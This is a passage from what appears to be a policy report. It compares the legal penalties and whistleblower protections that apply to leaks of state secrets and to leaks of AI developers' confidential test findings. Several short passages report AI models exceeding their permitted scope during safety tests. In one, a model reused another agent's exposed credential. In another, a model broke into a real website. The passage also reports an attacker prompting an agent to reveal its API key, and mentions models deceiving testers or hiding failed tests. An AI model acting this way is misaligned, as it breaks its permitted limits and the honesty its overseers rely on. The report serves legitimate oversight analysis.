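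Daniel Hale, a former intelligence contractor, got 45 months in 2021 for giving journalists documents about the American programme of killing suspected militants with drones (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*). Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, got 15 years for posting hundreds of pages of secrets on the social media platform Discord. The attorney general said he did it to impress anonymous friends online, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, got 37 months for leaking documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran. The judge refused the government's request for a much longer term because Rahman had quickly cooperated and pleaded guilty, The Intercept (2025) reported.

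In 2024, a judge sentenced Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for releasing the agency's hacking tools and for unrelated crimes. RCFP's *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case* describes this as the longest sentence for such a disclosure outside traditional spying for a state. By contrast, John Bolton received six months in December 2026 for sending classified information to relatives (Associated Press, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison*, 2026). Someone considering a leak therefore knows that a conviction is likely to bring prison time but has little idea how much.

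Section 793(f) also makes gross negligence a crime, but James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2016 that his staff had found only one case under that provision in 99 years. Someone with a clearance who makes an honest mistake is much more likely to be reprimanded or lose the clearance, and with it the job, than to be prosecuted.

### How few leakers face charges

By the government's count, about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to American classified information in October 2019. Agencies sent the Justice Department 120 reports of suspected leaks in 2017 and 88 in 2018, compared with an average of 39 a year under Obama, according to totals obtained by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists. Prosecutors charged only a handful of people with leaking to the press in 2017 and 2018.

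Columbia law professor David Pozen estimated in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the US government had historically indicted fewer than three in a thousand people who broke the leak laws. The estimate is rough because nobody can count undetected leaks. He also doubted that the government wanted to catch every leaker, because senior officials find leaking useful and do it too. Trials can also expose further secrets, which gives agencies a reason not to prosecute.

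Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. By that standard, the Espionage Act seems a weaker deterrent than its maximum sentences suggest. The risk of being caught is much higher, however, for someone who leaks whole documents that few people have opened, since agencies can check who opened them. Teixeira posted secrets for more than a year, despite two warnings from his superiors about his handling of intelligence, but the FBI arrested him about a week after newspapers reported the leak.

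Many recent leakers got their access through technical jobs. Teixeira maintained other people's classified workstations, and Perez-Lugones was a systems administrator, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which is responsible for finding leakers. The FBI arrested him in 2025 after he left material at a prearranged spot, according to Cullum's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (2026). A review panel should probably vet the people who run its computers at least as carefully as its experts.

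Overseers have sometimes leaked, with mild consequences. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unreleased, unclassified draft of its report on the Iran-contra affair. James Wolfe, the committee's security director for nearly three decades, went to prison for two months after admitting in 2018 that he had lied to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information. Two cases in more than forty years are too few to measure how often overseers leak, but they show that a criminal statute does not guarantee a heavy sentence.

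### What a developer can win in court

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. A judge can order the defendant to stop using or disclosing the secret, and can award the owner's actual loss plus any of the defendant's gains not already counted in that loss. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice that amount and the owner's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can have marshals seize property without warning the defendant. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

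Under the Act, a person who discloses a secret without consent is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that there was a duty to protect it, even if they did not profit. A reviewer who publishes a developer's training method to warn the public is therefore liable, apart from a narrow protection for reporting suspected crimes in confidence. The developer can also sue for breach of the NDA. Motive generally does not matter in contract law, so a reviewer breaches the NDA whether they give a file to a newspaper or email it to the wrong address.

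Proving the loss is harder. An economist can estimate how much a rival saves by copying a training method. But if a reviewer reveals only that a model hid a failed safety test, customers may leave, and the developer would have to show how many left because of the leak, and that the loss came from the breach rather than from the model's behaviour. Courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract. An NDA is therefore least useful for recovering money over the embarrassing findings that a reviewer might most want to reveal.

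An injunction may also come too late, or be sought against someone who never promised confidentiality. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop a website owner from publishing Ford's confidential documents, because banning publication in advance would have violated the First Amendment. Newspapers that receive state secrets are similarly protected from such orders. Under both commercial confidentiality and state classification, it is usually easier to take legal action against the person who broke a promise of secrecy than against the publisher.

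### The intent behind section 1832

Criminal law is more demanding than the civil Act. Under section 1832, prosecutors must prove both that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that the defendant intended or knew that the act would injure the owner. A reviewer who publishes evidence of danger may well know that it will hurt the developer, but that knowledge meets only the second requirement.

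If the reviewer published details of a training method, a prosecutor could argue that the reviewer must have known competitors would read them and benefit economically. Section 1832 makes this argument difficult because it requires "intent" for the economic benefit, while "intending or knowing" is enough for the injury to the owner. According to the Justice Department's manual for intellectual property cases, the section does not cover someone who takes a trade secret without intending that anyone benefit economically.

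A jury could still infer intent from what the reviewer knew, especially if the reviewer sent the material to a competitor or planned to sell a book. A reviewer who published the safety finding without the method would have a much stronger defense.

Prosecutors could also use laws other than Section 1832. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are based, makes it a crime to take or copy a trade secret with intent to deprive its owner of control over it, even if no one benefits. Publishing a secret arguably deprives the owner of control. The Supreme Court has also treated a company's confidential information as property under the federal fraud laws. A conscientious leaker may therefore face some risk of prosecution, although prosecution is much less certain than under the Espionage Act.

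### Linwei Ding's year in prison

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is a clear recent example of criminal law protecting AI secrets. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 to May 2023 he copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. While he was in China promoting it, an intern used his Google ID card so that he seemed to be in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

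Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

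Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. At most, he wrote, Ding had later formed a plan to make money off that government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood because they require only an intended economic benefit to someone other than Google, and no foreign state needs to be involved.

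On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The federal guidelines tie sentences for theft largely to the owner's loss, so the low range suggests that prosecutors had trouble showing the theft had cost Google much.

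Ding also had to pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) put it at $25,000. Either fine is small compared with the technology's likely value to a competitor. Ding appealed.

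Ding took valuable commercial secrets while planning a competing business, and his sentence was about a quarter the length of Hale's. One pair of cases cannot settle how the two systems compare, but it is hard to argue from this pair that prison is as serious a threat to a thief of AI secrets as to a cleared official.

The case may also help a reviewer who leaks for reasons of conscience. Chhabria examined exactly whom Ding had meant to benefit, and acquitted him on half the counts because prosecutors had not proved that intent. A judge who applied section 1832 as carefully would probably want proof that the reviewer meant someone to profit.

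Prosecutors can do much less about thieves outside the country. The government has begun to use sanctions, which can cut foreign buyers off from American business without a trial. Sanctions may discourage buyers, but they do not recover the stolen secret. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first use, in February 2026, of a 2022 law that provides for sanctions over trade-secret theft. The State Department sanctioned a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the department also sanctioned Ding's business network in October.

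### Damages, bankruptcy and the loss of access

Suppose a reviewer's leak costs a developer $500 million, and the reviewer is a nonprofit with $20 million. A court can order the nonprofit to pay the full amount, but the developer can collect at most $20 million. The nonprofit would face the same loss if the leak had cost $50 million, because either judgment would bankrupt it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who cannot pay for all the harm they may cause have too little financial reason to prevent it.

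The case of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project for Uber, shows how differently damages can affect a company and an individual. Uber settled a trade-secret lawsuit brought by Google's sister company Waymo for shares worth about $245 million and stayed in business. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy after losing a separate dispute with Google over his employment contract and owing it about $179 million. A large reviewer such as Accenture is much like Uber. It can pay damages, so any increase in its potential liability gives it a financial reason to take more care, and it has other clients who would notice a breach.

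Small organisations may still fear a lawsuit more than large ones do. Legal fees could use up a nonprofit's funds, which donors gave for other purposes, even if it won. A developer could also sue without expecting to collect anything. So the threat of damages probably makes a small nonprofit very wary of any dispute, but gives it little more reason to avoid a disastrous breach than a minor one.

A developer can also punish a leak by withdrawing future access. It can do this immediately, without proving a breach or a loss, and other developers may do the same. Losing access would prevent METR from doing most of its work, leaving its researchers with only public models.

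A cleared official who loses a clearance suffers something similar. But the Senate can replace a staff member and keep its access, whereas a single leaker at METR could cause all their colleagues to lose access too. That gives the organisation a strong reason to police itself, but it may do less to stop someone who thinks a model is about to kill people and has accepted the end of their career.

The same fear discourages criticism as well as leaks, as METR acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation. But the deterrent is less reliable than it looks, because developers have few credible reviewers to choose from. After METR disclosed two security failures in August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with it and gave it embedded roles that autumn.

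### Sora's testers in November 2024

The best-known deliberate leak by testers of an unreleased model involved Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access. On November 26, 2024, a group of them put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora through the testers' access, though they did not release the model itself. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that they could not share a video without its approval. OpenAI suspended access for all the testers after about three hours.

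After the artists' Sora leak, OpenAI said that their participation had been voluntary, and no lawsuit against them became public. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers about two weeks later, so the leak caused little lasting commercial damage, which may be why the company did not pursue the matter. The artists were protesting partly against OpenAI's control over publication. A safety reviewer who was free to describe its findings would have less reason to leak in protest.

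OpenAI could end the Sora leak by switching off the testers' access because they could use the model but had no copy of it. It could not have taken back a published document. Giving reviewers access through the developer's own systems, rather than copies of files, therefore limits the damage from both deliberate leaks and theft.

### METR's safeguards and its two incidents

METR's six confidentiality levels, animal codenames and separated projects limit how much any one person can reveal. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, METR makes a separate copy of its testing software that only the people on that project can open. Staff must not trade on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside information, and they must check for secrets in calendar event names, which can appear on displays outside meeting rooms. METR logs slips and near misses, reviews them afterwards,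 and praises staff who handle secrets carefully, whereas punishing every slip would give staff a reason to hide later ones.

Its technical controls include physical security keys for logging in, a list of programs that may run on work computers, and automatic alerts for unusual access. These measures are aimed mostly at accidents and outsiders, and a trusted researcher could still repeat a finding from memory.

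METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents on August 31. In March, a researcher without sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had used AI to write the agents' control panel, and a flaw in it switched off the login check without warning. An attacker found the exposed panel, asked an agent to reveal its API key (a code that lets software use a developer's models), and used the key to run public models for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000.

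The theft went unnoticed because METR's staff were used to very heavy model usage and meaningless error messages, and because a developer had supplied the credits free, so no large bill arrived. Nobody could set a spending limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and requires a security review before researchers make an application public.

The May incident came closer to the secrets that developers care about. After a tip-off, METR watched attackers probe its public systems, try to phish its staff and use AI agents to look for weaknesses. They seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. At about the same time, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to reach a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive output.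 The attackers tried that part of the system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found it, reported it privately and received a reward.

METR believes that the attackers saw no sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultants, Calif, checked its findings on the March theft, but the public has only METR's account, and several AI companies suggested minor changes to the wording before METR published it. The account is still more informative than most organisations' accounts of their failures, since it includes the embarrassing detail that sensitive data was in the wrong database. METR then hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

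No NDA or criminal statute could have prevented these incidents directly. The researcher meant no harm, and the attackers had no agreement with METR. The government has the same difficulty with its own secrets. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for clearances. Legal penalties can encourage a reviewer to spend money on security, but its protection against theft depends on how it spends that money.

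### What OpenAI announced in August

In a statement published on August 4, OpenAI (2026) mainly addressed the danger that a model under test might act on real systems outside the test, rather than leaks by outside reviewers. It promised to review its approach "in the coming weeks" but announced no new rules.

Two outside testers had reported problems. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during a simulated attack and found 19 events in which they exceeded their permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. Irregular, a security company, meant to run its tests offline but misconfigured them. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

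The promised review would cover internet access, isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how testers handle credentials such as passwords. Only credential handling has much to do with keeping a developer's secrets. In one of the British events, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access code that another developer's agent had left in public view. An agent that exposes a credential this way has no motive for a prosecutor to prove and has signed no contract, so legal responsibility would have to fall on whoever was running it.

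### Grimes's model of failing secrets

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, published a model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to estimate how long a large group could keep a secret. He assumed that each person who knows it has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in any year. If *N* people know, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

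and the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

He estimated *p* from real secrets that had come out. For the National Security Agency's surveillance, he assumed that 30,000 people had known for about six years before Edward Snowden's disclosures. If the secret had an even chance of lasting that long, then 6φ = ln 2, so φ is about 0.116 and *p* is about 0.0000041, or one in 245,000 per person per year. He also used an FBI scandal over flawed forensic work, assuming that about 500 people had known for six years. The same calculation gives a *p* sixty times as high, about one in 4,100.

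Consider a developer's secret that 5,000 employees know, and a separate one known only to a panel of 50 reviewers. After two years, the model gives these chances of exposure:

| People who know | With the lower *p* | With the higher *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reviewers | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 5,000 employees | 4.0% | 76% |

Sharing the employees' secret with the panel, so that 5,050 people know it, raises the chance of exposure by less than 0.2 percentage points with either value of *p*. By this estimate, a developer that already trusts thousands of staff gains very little secrecy by excluding a few dozen reviewers. The calculation assumes that reviewers are no more likely to leak than employees. They might be more likely to leak, because many chose the work out of concern about AI, or less likely, because their organisation's survival depends on discretion.

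The estimates are hard to trust, first because the same model gives 4% or 76% depending on which historical case it uses. The figure of 30,000 people is also doubtful because it was roughly the agency's whole workforce. If far fewer people knew about the programme, the true *p* would be higher. On the other hand, Grimes could study only secrets that had failed, which makes people look more likely to leak than they are. Critics also found a mathematical error that sometimes made the cumulative chance of exposure fall when a group shrank over time, and he published a correction. The error does not affect the example above, where the number of people stays constant.

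The model also assumes that people leak independently and at a steady rate, but a reviewer's temptation to leak probably rises sharply when the developer ignores an alarming finding. The model omits thefts by outsiders, such as the March theft at METR.

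## Whom a bound reviewer may lawfully tell

When an agency or developer neither acts on a reviewer's report of a serious danger nor tells the public, the reviewer is probably less likely to leak it if the law lets them tell someone outside the organisation. American law gives people inside intelligence agencies a set route for reporting to Congress. People who review AI developers have no equivalent, but they risk much less if they tell the wrong person.

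### Inspectors general and the intelligence committees

Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. An urgent concern may be a serious or flagrant problem, an abuse, a breach of law or a deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a disagreement about policy. An agency employee who thought a secret system was dangerous could therefore use this route without showing that anyone had broken the law.

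The agency always learns of a complaint before Congress does. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Employees whose complaints fail this test can still approach the committees, but must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions on how to make contact securely.

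An agency head can also ignore the deadline. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it, because Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it was not an urgent concern under the Act. Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing its contents. After public pressure the committees received it in late September, about six weeks after the officer had filed it. It reached them mainly because Atkinson was willing to disclose that it had been withheld. Trump dismissed him the following April.

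The 1998 Act did not protect complainants from reprisals. Congress added protection for employees in 2014 and for contractors in 2018, but left the president to enforce it, so people who lose their jobs over a complaint generally cannot use it to sue. They may also struggle to get legal advice, because they cannot show classified material to a lawyer unless the lawyer has a clearance and the government's permission to see it. The president's attempt to revoke the lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance was therefore a concern for his clients too.

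Overseers often receive such complaints themselves and may have nobody else to tell. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was. It concerned the bulk collection of phone records, which Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, exposed two years later.

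### No public-interest defence

Snowden's case shows how little the law protects people who disclose secrets to the public. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in June 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the phone records programme he had revealed, but the ruling gave him no defence, because the Espionage Act does not exempt people who expose unlawful activity. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, protects some disclosures to the press, but not disclosures of properly classified information.

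British judges ruled similarly in *R v Shayler* (2002). David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, had given documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997 and said he was exposing wrongdoing. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave him no public-interest defence, and that this was compatible with his right to freedom of expression. Lord Bingham reasoned that the ban was not absolute, because Shayler could have gone to a staff counsellor, the police, the attorney general or ministers, or asked for permission to publish, and a court could have reviewed a refusal. A jury convicted him that November, and he received a six-month sentence.

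Bingham's argument depends on those routes working, but a former officer who distrusts the service has little means of checking that they do. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive complaints. Parliament replaced older espionage laws in 2023 but adopted neither proposal.

The rule in *Shayler* might not bind staff of the UK AI Security Institute in the same way. For most civil servants, the 1989 Act punishes only damaging disclosures on listed subjects, such as defence, intelligence and international relations, and a developer's test results might fall outside them. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 also protects British workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and it voids contract terms that would prevent a protected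 report. Workers lose that protection if making the disclosure is itself a crime. An institute employee could therefore have more legal protection when disclosing a developer's secret than when disclosing a state secret about the same model.

### Reporting a developer's suspected crimes

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 includes an exception for whistleblowers (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). An individual is immune from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who files a lawsuit can also include a trade secret in a court document filed under seal.

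CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) describes this as a "cone of silence". Officials and attorneys have their own duties of secrecy, so prosecutors can learn of a crime without competitors learning anything. Because the company keeps its trade secret, the immunity is easier to justify than a right to publish.

The immunity covers "an individual", so an outside reviewer need not be an employee to qualify. The section also requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, a term that here includes contractors and consultants. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from the person who should have received it. A METR researcher who reported a suspected crime would have a strong claim to immunity, but METR itself, which signed the contract,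 would have a weaker one because "individual" may not cover an organisation.

A reviewer bound by commercial confidentiality is in several ways freer to report wrongdoing than one with a security clearance. The commercial reviewer needs only to suspect a violation, does not have to persuade an inspector general or notify an agency head, and can choose among thousands of officials. The reviewer can also talk to a lawyer first, and that lawyer does not need a clearance.

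Courts have not always accepted the immunity early in a case. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken company documents said he had given them to his lawyer because he was considering a whistleblower case. The judge refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because nothing yet established that purpose. The defence succeeded early in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), where a former employee had already sued the company and shared its documents with her lawyer. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First* (2018) concludes that the immunity is easier to invoke after suing. A reviewer who gives files to a lawyer should therefore record the reason at the time.

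The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of the NDA. A reviewer would then rely on public policy, the doctrine that excused Sperry-Sun's warning to its client's neighbour. Judges accept this defence fairly readily for reports to the government, but much less readily for reports to newspapers.

Joshua Callington worked as an auditor for UL, a company that checks its customers' suppliers for abuses such as child labour. He became a named source for a *New York Times* article in December 2023 about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL dismissed him and sued. It alleged that he had moved more than 76,000 documents to his own accounts and given some of them to the newspaper.

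In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois refused to strike out UL's lawsuit, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025). She agreed that the subject was of public interest, but held that laws protecting reports to government authorities do not create a public policy in favour of giving confidential files to the press. The ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts, but Callington's position was similar to an AI reviewer's, since he had promised confidentiality in order to inspect other companies and then concluded that the inspections were failing.

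### Dangers that break no law

The main weakness of section 1833(b) is its restriction to suspected violations of law. Suppose a reviewer finds that an unreleased model gives unusually good help with making a pathogen, and thinks the developer's safeguards are too weak. If no law requires stronger safeguards, the reviewer has no violation to report. Telling a health official about the model could breach the NDA, and the immunity would not cover any trade secret in the warning.

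Some federal health or security officials would badly want such a warning and could keep it secret, but the law permits the reviewer to tell them about a minor fraud in the same company and not about this. The reason for this odd result is that "violation of law" is a fairly clear test, whereas a test based on danger would let reviewers disclose secrets whenever they judged a risk differently from the developer. However, officials have been able to report an "urgent concern" under a test closer to danger since 1998, and this has not led to many frivolous complaints.

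New AI laws have narrowed the gap without changing the immunity. California, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about whether they are following them. If the developer in the example had promised stronger safeguards in its framework, its failure to use them could count as a suspected violation, and the reviewer could take the evidence to the state's attorney general. Reviewers would have less to report about a developer that promised little.

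A developer could also agree by contract that a reviewer may tell a named government office, in confidence, about any severe and unresolved risk. The excerpts OpenAI has published from reviewers' contracts include no such clause, but the full contracts might.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the SEC's rule

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreements also forbade them to reveal that this restriction existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused even though he had nearly $2 million at stake.

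Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not do so, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to accept public disclosure of risks when internal routes had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

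In July *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower payments. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. In October it published its policy on how employees can raise concerns.

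The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits anyone from impeding an individual from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Arnold & Porter reported that by late 2025 the SEC had brought 34 actions against public and private companies over restrictive terms. A company can breach the rule by putting such a term in an agreement, even if it never enforces it.

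The rule also protects people who are not employees. In January 2024 JPMorgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements it had asked clients to sign, which let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact it voluntarily. One excerpt from an OpenAI agreement is similar in that it allows disclosures the law requires and does not mention voluntary ones. The full agreement may include an exception elsewhere, and any reviewer who signs such an agreement should check for one.

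A reviewer could use this route if, for example, a developer told investors that a model had passed a test it had failed. The developer need not be listed on a stock exchange, because fraud rules also apply to private companies that sell shares. But the rule covers only possible breaches of securities law, and a developer that told investors the truth about a dangerous model would not breach that law simply by building it.

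### Europe's wider exceptions

Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects considerably more disclosures than section 1833(b). Courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. The misconduct need not be illegal, and the disclosure need not be made in confidence. Article 5 also protects disclosures made in exercising freedom of expression. It does not expressly cover contract claims over confidential information that is not a trade secret, and national courts must decide what counts as "misconduct" or "wrongdoing".

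The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. They can report to the organisation or directly to the authorities, and the European Commission opened a channel for reports about AI in November 2025. A person may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Someone who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

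Like the American immunity, the directive applies only to breaches of law, but under the AI Act more dangers count as breaches. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so leaving a severe risk unaddressed can break the law. The reviewer who worried about the pathogen would therefore probably have a breach to report in the EU.

The Whistleblower Directive leaves the rules protecting classified information unchanged. It may not help the best-known reviewers either. METR works in California with Californian companies, and an American judge hearing a claim under an American contract would have little reason to apply the directive.

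### Protection for reviewers who are not employees

Immunity stops a developer from winning a lawsuit over a disclosure, but not from retaliating in other ways. Laws against retaliation are meant to prevent this, but they are mostly written for whistleblowers who work for the company.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with power to act | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 |
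| New York's general labour law | Employees and some independent contractors | A supervisor or a public body | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in Congress | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer | A breach of federal law, a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft |
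| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, the self-employed and contractors' staff | The organisation, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | A breach of the EU's AI Act or other listed EU law |

SB 53 almost certainly does not cover METR's embedded reviewers, because Anthropic does not employ them. An Anthropic employee who took the same finding to the attorney general would be legally protected from retaliation. If nobody has breached SB 53, however, that protection applies only when the danger involves a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

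The 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill on registering AI auditors, would have stopped an auditing firm from silencing or punishing employees who reported the firm's breaches. That could help a reviewer whose managers suppressed a finding to please a developer, but it would not help a reviewer report the developer itself.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It covers failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the bill's most valuable feature, because many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took more than 180 days, go to court. Those who won would get their jobs back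 and twice their lost pay.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, covers independent contractors but leaves out many reviewers, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, so a METR researcher would be protected against METR but probably not against Anthropic. An independent consultant whom Anthropic paid directly would be protected against Anthropic. METR's refusal to take developers' money makes its findings more credible, but under this bill it would also leave its staff with less protection from developers.

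The remedies also suit outside reviewers poorly. The bill prohibits discrimination in the conditions of someone's work, but the reprisal METR has most reason to fear is a developer declining its next evaluation. Retaliation is hard to prove even for employees. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and said the two events were unrelated. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in such a position can prove otherwise.

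The bill would also leave trade-secret law unchanged. It protects only "lawful" disclosures, and section 1833(b) would still not cover a reviewer who gave Congress a trade secret about a legal but dangerous model. A developer could therefore argue that the disclosure was unlawful and the bill did not apply. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed a ban on using confidentiality agreements to impede reports, modelled on the SEC's rule. Its proposal would also protect public disclosure when other routes had failed or the danger was imminent and serious. A clause granting immunity for reports of severe danger would settle more directly whether such a reviewer is protected.

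The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical terms in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, although the 2025 bill already included them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes, and any bill not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

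### Whether the commercial reviewer is freer

In the United States, a reviewer bound by commercial confidentiality is clearly freer to report a suspected crime than one bound by classification. The commercial reviewer can go straight to a prosecutor or a lawyer without notifying the developer, and has an immunity that Congress wrote into trade-secret law for this purpose. Someone reporting a crime inside an intelligence agency must use particular offices, and the agency will learn of the report.

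A cleared official has a better route than a private reviewer for reporting a danger that breaks no law. An agency employee can report a serious problem and expect the intelligence committees to hear of it. A private reviewer who tells a senator about a similar problem at a developer could be in breach of contract, and outside Europe would have no statute to rely on. This matters because many of the most alarming findings, such as a model deceiving its testers, are not crimes.

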